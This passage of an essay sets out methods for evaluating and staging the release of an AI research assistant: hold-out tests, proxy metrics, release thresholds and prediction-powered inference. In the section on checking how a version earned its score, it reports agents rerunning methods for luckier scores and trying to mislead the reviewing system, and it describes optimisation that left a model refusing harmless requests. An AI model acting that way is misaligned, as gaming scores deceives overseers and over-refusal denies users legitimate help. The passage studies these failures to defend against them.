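The simplest protection against luck is to keep some test cases out of the selection. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current versions on 64 such questions removed the average overstatement, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the winner from picking the wrong winner. A hidden test that the team runs after choosing can correct the estimate but can't improve the choice. If the team uses the test to choose, it will need another to measure how good the choice was. It could divide its 400 old projects into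 one set for development, one for choosing between finalists and one for an occasional final check, but each set would be small.

Rotating the measure means regularly replacing the test cases or the raters, so that a version's luck does not carry over. Hu and Tang used new questions in every round of one experiment, but the final results were no better. Rotation does little if every new panel has the same bias towards exciting ideas. Changing the kind of measure, for example from ratings to replications, is more likely to expose a version that has only learned to please reviewers. The team would have to score the current version on both the old and new measures, or it could mistake an easier test for progress.

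Another option is to test the tool in a field that played no part in its development. In April, such a test showed that the second-best method failed on coding. But the new field has to be different enough. Wen and colleagues found that methods which exploited patterns in their mathematics and coding datasets also worked on harder questions of the same type, because those questions contained the same patterns. The team could develop its assistant on projects about deception and test it on projects that study models' internal signals.

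The team should also track harms that its proxy does not measure. In a week-long run on a larger model, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and checked whether the model had started refusing harmless requests. The highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0, but the best one that passed all the checks reached 21.6. In every attempt that scored between those two, the model had become too quick to refuse. The team would similarly need to check that an assistant selected for its replication rate had not steered people towards safe, dull questions.

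Someone also has to check how a version earned its score. In the August study, an AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and one rerun reached the top three in its ranking. In eight, the agent had tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. The researchers did not select any of the 39, but the monitor may have missed others. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on raising its score could do more to manipulate the evaluation.

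People should therefore read some of the work themselves. Wen and colleagues spent much less time checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, though they expect future methods to be harder to understand. If one in ten of the assistant's plans earns its rating by a trick, a person who reads 20 plans at random has an 88% chance of seeing at least one that does. If one in a hundred does, the chance is 18%. The reader also has to recognise the trick, which is difficult when the plan describes the kind of result they hope to see.

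## Deciding what to release while outcomes are pending

Every six weeks the team has a new version of its assistant and some short-term measurements of it, but doesn't yet know how the research done with it will turn out. The team can release the version to everyone, to some researchers or to nobody. The right choice depends on how likely the measurements are to be right and how much harm the new version would do if they were wrong.

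### How sure the team needs to be

Suppose the proxies favour a new feature that ranks research proposals. If they are right that it helps, it will add 4 good projects per hundred. If they are wrong, it will cost 6. Let *p* be the probability that the proxies have the right sign. The expected gain from release is:

4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6

Release is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above 0.60. In general, with a gain of *G* and a loss of *L*, the threshold is *L*/(*G* + *L*). If a wrong decision would lose 30 good projects instead of 6, the threshold rises to 30/34, or 0.88.

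| Probability that the proxies are right | Expected gain if a wrong call loses 6 | Expected gain if a wrong call loses 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −13.0 |
| 0.7 | +1.0 | −6.2 |
| 0.9 | +3.0 | +0.6 |

Estimating *p* is the hard part. To do it directly, the team would need past trials of similar changes with both proxies and verdicts. If the proxies had the right sign in every trial, the team would need six trials to conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is above 0.60, and 24 to conclude that it is above 0.88. Each trial would also have to be large enough to reveal the true sign, and trials with 100 researchers in each group are often too small.

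The team has no such trials, so its first estimates of *p* will be judgments. Platform experts also rely on judgment. Sigerson and colleagues report that they thought it appropriate to adjust a predicted long-run effect when decision-makers know how a new experiment differs from earlier ones. To keep its own hopes out of the estimate, the team could ask five people who did not build the feature to write down *p* separately. They should know how many versions the feature beat, since the top scorer among many versions is more likely to have been lucky. If their answers range from 0.55 to 0.80 with a median of 0.70, the feature passes a threshold of 0.60, although the lowest answer is below it, and fails a threshold of 0.88, which is above every answer.

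### The price of waiting

Suppose *p* is 0.70, a wrong call loses 6, and a trial will reveal the truth after three years. If the team starts 100 projects a year, its three options have these expected gains in good projects:

| Policy | Change useful for six weeks | Change useful for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Release and never check | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Wait three years, then release if the verdict is good | 0 | 5.6 |
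| Release now, withdraw if the verdict is bad | 0.1 | 8.6 |

Waiting gains nothing for a version that lasts six weeks. For a change that lasts five years, provisional release is best. But if *p* were 0.50, waiting would be better than provisional release (4 good projects against 1), because the change would be expected to do harm in the first three years.

A three-year study is therefore much more useful if it tests something that will outlast any single version of a tool. *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) proposes that trials of health apps test the principle behind an app instead of one fixed version. Developers could not correct the faults of a fixed version during the trial. Under the proposal, researchers state the principle and list the features that belong to it before the trial starts. They may then change anything else, provided they report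 the changes.

The team's principle might be that the share of good projects rises when an assistant ranks a researcher's own proposals and explains the ranking, but leaves the choice to the researcher. The team could then fix bugs or rewrite the explanations during the trial. Letting the assistant choose would change the principle and require a new trial.

This approach works less well for AI tools than for health apps. An exercise app that moves from typed entries to automatic tracking still helps people monitor their exercise, but a new AI model may rank proposals by quite different standards. The team could have the old and new models rank the same 100 old proposals, and start a new trial if the rankings differ a lot.

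### The dispute over acting early

Some people want to use AI in alignment research soon, arguing that delay has its own dangers. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that AI will greatly speed up work on making AI more capable. There might then not be enough time for safety research if it still depended on slow and scarce human labour. Carlsmith would first use AI to do a great deal of the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Some of that work would improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research, which people often have to judge mostly by thinking about the argument. Carlsmith also counts poor evaluation among the main ways the plan could fail, so the argument for urgency does not justify trusting research just because it looks good.

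Bowkis and colleagues put more weight on errors that nobody notices. Training an AI system to win human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch but leaves the ones they miss, which alignment researchers may not discover in time to prevent harm. Individually sound studies can also add up to a false conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose three studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. If all three rely on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and would all miss the fault in that case, they will all miss it at least 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must perform hard-to-check tasks like these reliably the first time.

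Forethought sees merit in both releasing tools early and waiting. Releasing early versions lets developers learn from real use, but people may keep trusting a mediocre tool because it is already popular. Forethought doubts that early development makes this more likely, since some tool will be first anyway. It is more worried about tools for conceptual research, which people may adopt before anyone can tell whether they help.

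The break-even calculation can include the losses from delay. If holding a change back loses *c* good projects per hundred, releasing it is the better choice when *p* is above (*L* − *c*)/(*G* + *L*). With *c* = 2, the threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.40 when a wrong release loses 6, but only from 0.88 to 0.82 when it loses 30. Urgency is therefore a good reason to release a proposal ranker on fairly weak evidence, but a poor reason to release a tool that could do much more damage.

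The calculation cannot settle the larger dispute. If a wrong release and a delay could both contribute to a catastrophe, then *L* and *c* are both enormous, and the answer depends mostly on which is larger, but nobody has measured either. Few decisions about a research assistant have stakes this high, though, and the team can treat the exceptions separately.

### A release procedure

For each change, the team would take five steps:

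1. Sort it by how much a wrong call could cost and how easily people could undo the harm. Restoring old software takes minutes, but a researcher may already have spent six months on a bad project. Lost skills and misplaced trust may take longer to repair.
2. Set the required evidence before looking at the results.
3. Release the change provisionally. Where its benefit is uncertain, choose the first users by lot, so that the release is also an experiment.
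4. Name the study that will confirm or refute the benefit, the person responsible for it and its deadline.
5. Write down what result would lead to withdrawal. If the study misses its deadline, the team withdraws the change by default.

The default matters because a provisional release easily becomes permanent when nobody finishes the study. Accelerated approval of cancer drugs works similarly, although a missed study deadline does not automatically remove the drug from the market.

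| Class | What a mistake would do | Evidence before release | First release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Users can usually see and correct it | Tests with known answers | Nearly everyone |
| Moderate | It may stay hidden, but affects projects one at a time | *p* above 0.60 by independent judgment, gains on two different kinds of measure, and a backtest | Half the researchers, by lot |
| Serious | It may stay hidden and affect many projects together, or a decision about safety | *p* above 0.88, supported by past trials of similar changes | A small trial only |

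The thresholds come from the invented gains and losses, so the team should recalculate them for each change.

### Correcting predictions with the first verdicts

When the first verdicts arrive, the team may have far more predictions than verdicts. Suppose 2,000 projects have reached their third year, half of them with proposal ranking, but the team can have judges assess only 100 from each half. If it used only those 200 verdicts, it would waste the information in the other 1,800 projects, but if it used only the surrogate index, it would have to trust the index's assumptions.

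Prediction-powered inference uses both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to obtain valid confidence intervals from a large set of predictions and a smaller set of true outcomes, without assuming anything about how good the predictions are. For an average, the formula, as *PERRY* (2025) gives it, is:

Corrected estimate = average prediction for all projects + average of (outcome − prediction) for judged projects

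| | With ranking | Without ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success, all projects | 52% | 45% | +7 points |
| Predicted success, judged projects | 51% | 46% | +5 |
| Actual success, judged projects | 44% | 43% | +1 |
| Average error | −7 points | −3 points | −4 |
| Corrected success | 45% | 42% | +3 |

The index predicted a benefit of 7 points, but it overestimated projects with ranking more than projects without it. Correcting for this reduces the estimate to 3 points. The correction works because the team chose the judged projects at random, so the index's average error on them is a fair estimate of its average error on all 2,000.

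The method cannot make up for poor predictions, though. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges and gives a formula for the method's precision. Suppose the true success rate is 40%, an AI judge rates 2,000 projects, and people judge a separate random sample of 200. The human verdicts alone would estimate the success rate with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Adding an AI judge that is right 95% of the time would reduce this to 1.9 points, but one that is right 80% of the time would only reduce it to 3.3. With an AI judge that is right 70% of the time, the standard error would rise to 4.0, so the team would do better to use the human verdicts alone.

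*PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by adjusting how much the predictions count. For a treatment effect, its estimate is:

Effect in judged projects + λ × (predicted effect in all projects − predicted effect in judged projects)

In the table this is 1 + λ(7 − 5). Setting λ to 0 uses only the verdicts and gives 1 point, while setting it to 1 gives the original method's 3 points. The data determine λ, which is close to 0 when the predictions are poor.

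### Failures too small to detect

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) compares seven ways of estimating a long-run effect when only some outcomes have arrived, including a surrogate index, PPI++ and using the known outcomes alone. Most of the comparison uses simulated experiments in which the true effect is known.

When the surrogacy assumption held and a fifth of the outcomes were known, the index cut the typical error by about two-thirds compared with using those outcomes alone, while PPI++ cut it by less than a third. In a simulated six-week experiment, the index was as precise as the full results after two and a half weeks, while PPI++ took about five and a half weeks to reach that precision.

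The index became unreliable when part of the treatment's effect bypassed the proxy. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 68% of the time when a fifth of the effect bypassed the proxy, and 2% of the time when two-fifths did. The PPI++ intervals remained accurate in both cases.

Chen also used real data on 64,000 customers of an online shop, two-thirds of them randomly chosen to receive marketing emails. The proxy was a visit to the website and the outcome was a purchase. The emails brought in more visitors, and those visitors were more likely to buy than visitors who got no email (6.4% against 5.4%), which a count of visits doesn't measure. Chen hid 80% of the purchase outcomes at random, estimated the effect from the rest, and repeated this 500 times. The index's estimates were 24.9% too low on average, and its intervals contained the full-data result in only 7.2% of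 the repetitions.

Comparing the index with PPI++, and distrusting the index if they differ by more than chance would explain, can miss a bias large enough to make the index's intervals unreliable. In the shop's data, this check detected a problem in only 11% of the splits. In Chen's simulations with 10,000 people, the intervals became unreliable once about 9% of the effect bypassed the proxy, but the check did not usually detect the problem until the share reached 37%. With 100,000 people, the corresponding figures were 3% and 16%. Larger samples make the check more sensitive, but they also narrow the index's intervals, so a smaller bias is enough to make them unreliable.

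The check would be less reliable in a trial of 200 researchers. Chen tested it on a job-training experiment with 445 people, using their earnings from before the programme as the proxy, even though the programme could not have changed them. With a fifth of the outcomes known, the index missed 92% of the programme's effect, but the check flagged it in only 15% of splits. If the team's check finds no problem, that is very weak evidence that its index is sound.

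Chen recommends choosing PPI++ as the main analysis in advance and reporting the index alongside it. But PPI++ needs enough successes among the known outcomes for its intervals to be reliable. In one sample of 30,000 people where purchases were very rare, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time.

A biased index can still be useful for choosing what to launch. Chen simulated a company running 200 small experiments and launching changes with significant benefits. Decisions based on the index missed 40% of the possible gain. Those based on PPI++ missed 74%, because its estimates were more often too imprecise to justify a launch. When the proxy had the wrong sign in a tenth of the experiments, the index still did better overall, but it led to about three harmful launches per 200 experiments, compared with fewer than one for PPI++. This supports using the index for minor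 changes, where a mistake would do little harm, and requiring corrected estimates for serious ones.

### Why early results mislead

Prediction-powered inference depends on choosing the judged projects at random, and the projects that finish first are not a random sample. Suñé, Suñé and Montoro (2013), in *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication*, followed 785 drug trials that had ended. Half of those with positive results were published within 2.1 years of ending, compared with 3.2 years for those with negative results. By the end of the study, 85% of the positive trials and 69% of the negative ones had been published. *Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees*, a systematic review, describes a similar gap in another group of studies, with 25 months for positive results and 38.5 months for negative ones.

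Much the same is probably true of alignment projects, because people finish and share promising work sooner than disappointing work. Suppose 40% of projects succeed with or without the assistant. Without it, 60% of the successes and 30% of the failures have clear results after a year, so 57% of the early results are successes. If the assistant helps researchers write up their successes faster, so that 80% of them have clear results after a year, the figure rises to 64%. The team would see a gain of 7 points even though the assistant had produced no extra successes.

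The team's fixed three-year date avoids this, provided the judges assess either every project or a random sample, finished or not.

Even with fixed dates, the first verdicts will be on projects that used the oldest versions of the assistant. Chen simulated an experiment in which the treatment's effect grew over time and only the earliest fifth of participants had known outcomes. All four methods tested, including PPI++, underestimated the average effect by at least a third. When a random fifth had known outcomes instead, PPI++ worked well. The team should therefore treat its first verdicts as evidence about early versions and be cautious about applying them to the current one.

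Those verdicts also add to the proxies' record. Suppose the team gives its initial estimate of *p* = 0.70 as much weight as ten past trials, seven right and three wrong. The estimate rises to 8/11, or 0.73, if the proxies have the right sign in the first real trial, and falls to 7/11, or 0.64, if they have the wrong one. Starting from 0.70, the estimate would need 16 correct results in a row to exceed 0.88.

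### Three changes to the assistant

A new version of a literature search tool is a minor change because researchers can open a paper and see whether it is relevant, so most mistakes waste only minutes. If releasing a better version gains one good project per hundred and releasing a worse one loses one, the threshold for release is a 0.50 probability that the new version is better. Before release, it must find at least as many important papers as the old version on 50 questions for which specialists have already listed the important papers, and it must not invent references. The team then gives it to everyone except a random fifth of researchers, who keep the old version for six weeks. By the end of the six weeks, specialists compare the results of 200 searches without knowing which version produced them. If the share of important papers missed is at least 5 percentage points higher with the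 new version, the team withdraws it. The team also checks whether everyone has started reading the same few papers, which would make this a moderate change.

Proposal ranking is a moderate change, because a researcher may never learn that a rejected proposal was the better one. Its *p* is judged to be 0.70, above the threshold of 0.60, so it qualifies for provisional release if it also passes the backtest and raises two kinds of measure. The team gives it to 100 of the 200 researchers, chosen at random. The confirmatory study compares the two groups' three-year verdicts and is due three and a half years after the random selection.

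The withdrawal rule follows from the same numbers. Suppose the true effect is either +4 or −6 points, and the trial measures it with a standard error of 7 points. If the ranking group does about 3 points worse, the probability that ranking helps falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The team therefore commits to withdrawing the feature if the measured effect is −3 or lower. A result of −3 is far from statistically significant, but it reduces the expected benefit to about zero. This rule would withdraw a harmful ranker about two-thirds of the time and a helpful one about one-sixth of the time. If the team withdrew the feature only after a statistically significant loss, it would keep a harmful ranker in most cases.

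Letting the assistant select projects automatically, rather than only rank them, is a serious change because researchers would no longer compare the options themselves, and one blind spot in the assistant could affect every project. If a wrong call would lose 30 good projects per hundred, an estimate of 0.70 is far too low. If the team added a trial every six months, it would need more than ten years to collect 16 results that support the proxies. The stakes are lower where several good benchmarks can score the work within hours, and Anthropic's agents already choose their own methods for such problems.

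The team could still run a small trial. Researchers would register the project they want to do, and in a randomly chosen tenth of cases they would do the assistant's choice instead. If most of the expected loss comes from every project sharing a blind spot, limiting the assistant to a tenth of cases reduces that loss sharply. With a loss of 6 per hundred selected projects, the threshold would be 0.60 again. If the assistant chooses bad projects, the limit reduces the total damage but leaves the threshold at 0.88, and the team would need to decide whether the information from the trial was worth the expected loss.

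At 400 projects a year, the trial would take two and a half years to include 100 of the assistant's choices, and the last verdicts would arrive three years later. It would almost certainly detect a 30-point fall in success, and the team would end it if the measured effect were −10 points or lower. But it would not show what happens when one assistant chooses for a whole field. Even after a good result, the team should expand automatic selection gradually and keep testing whether researchers can still choose well without it. The team should not let the assistant decide which studies to run as evidence that a new AI system is safe, since a mistake there might not be discovered until the system was already in use.
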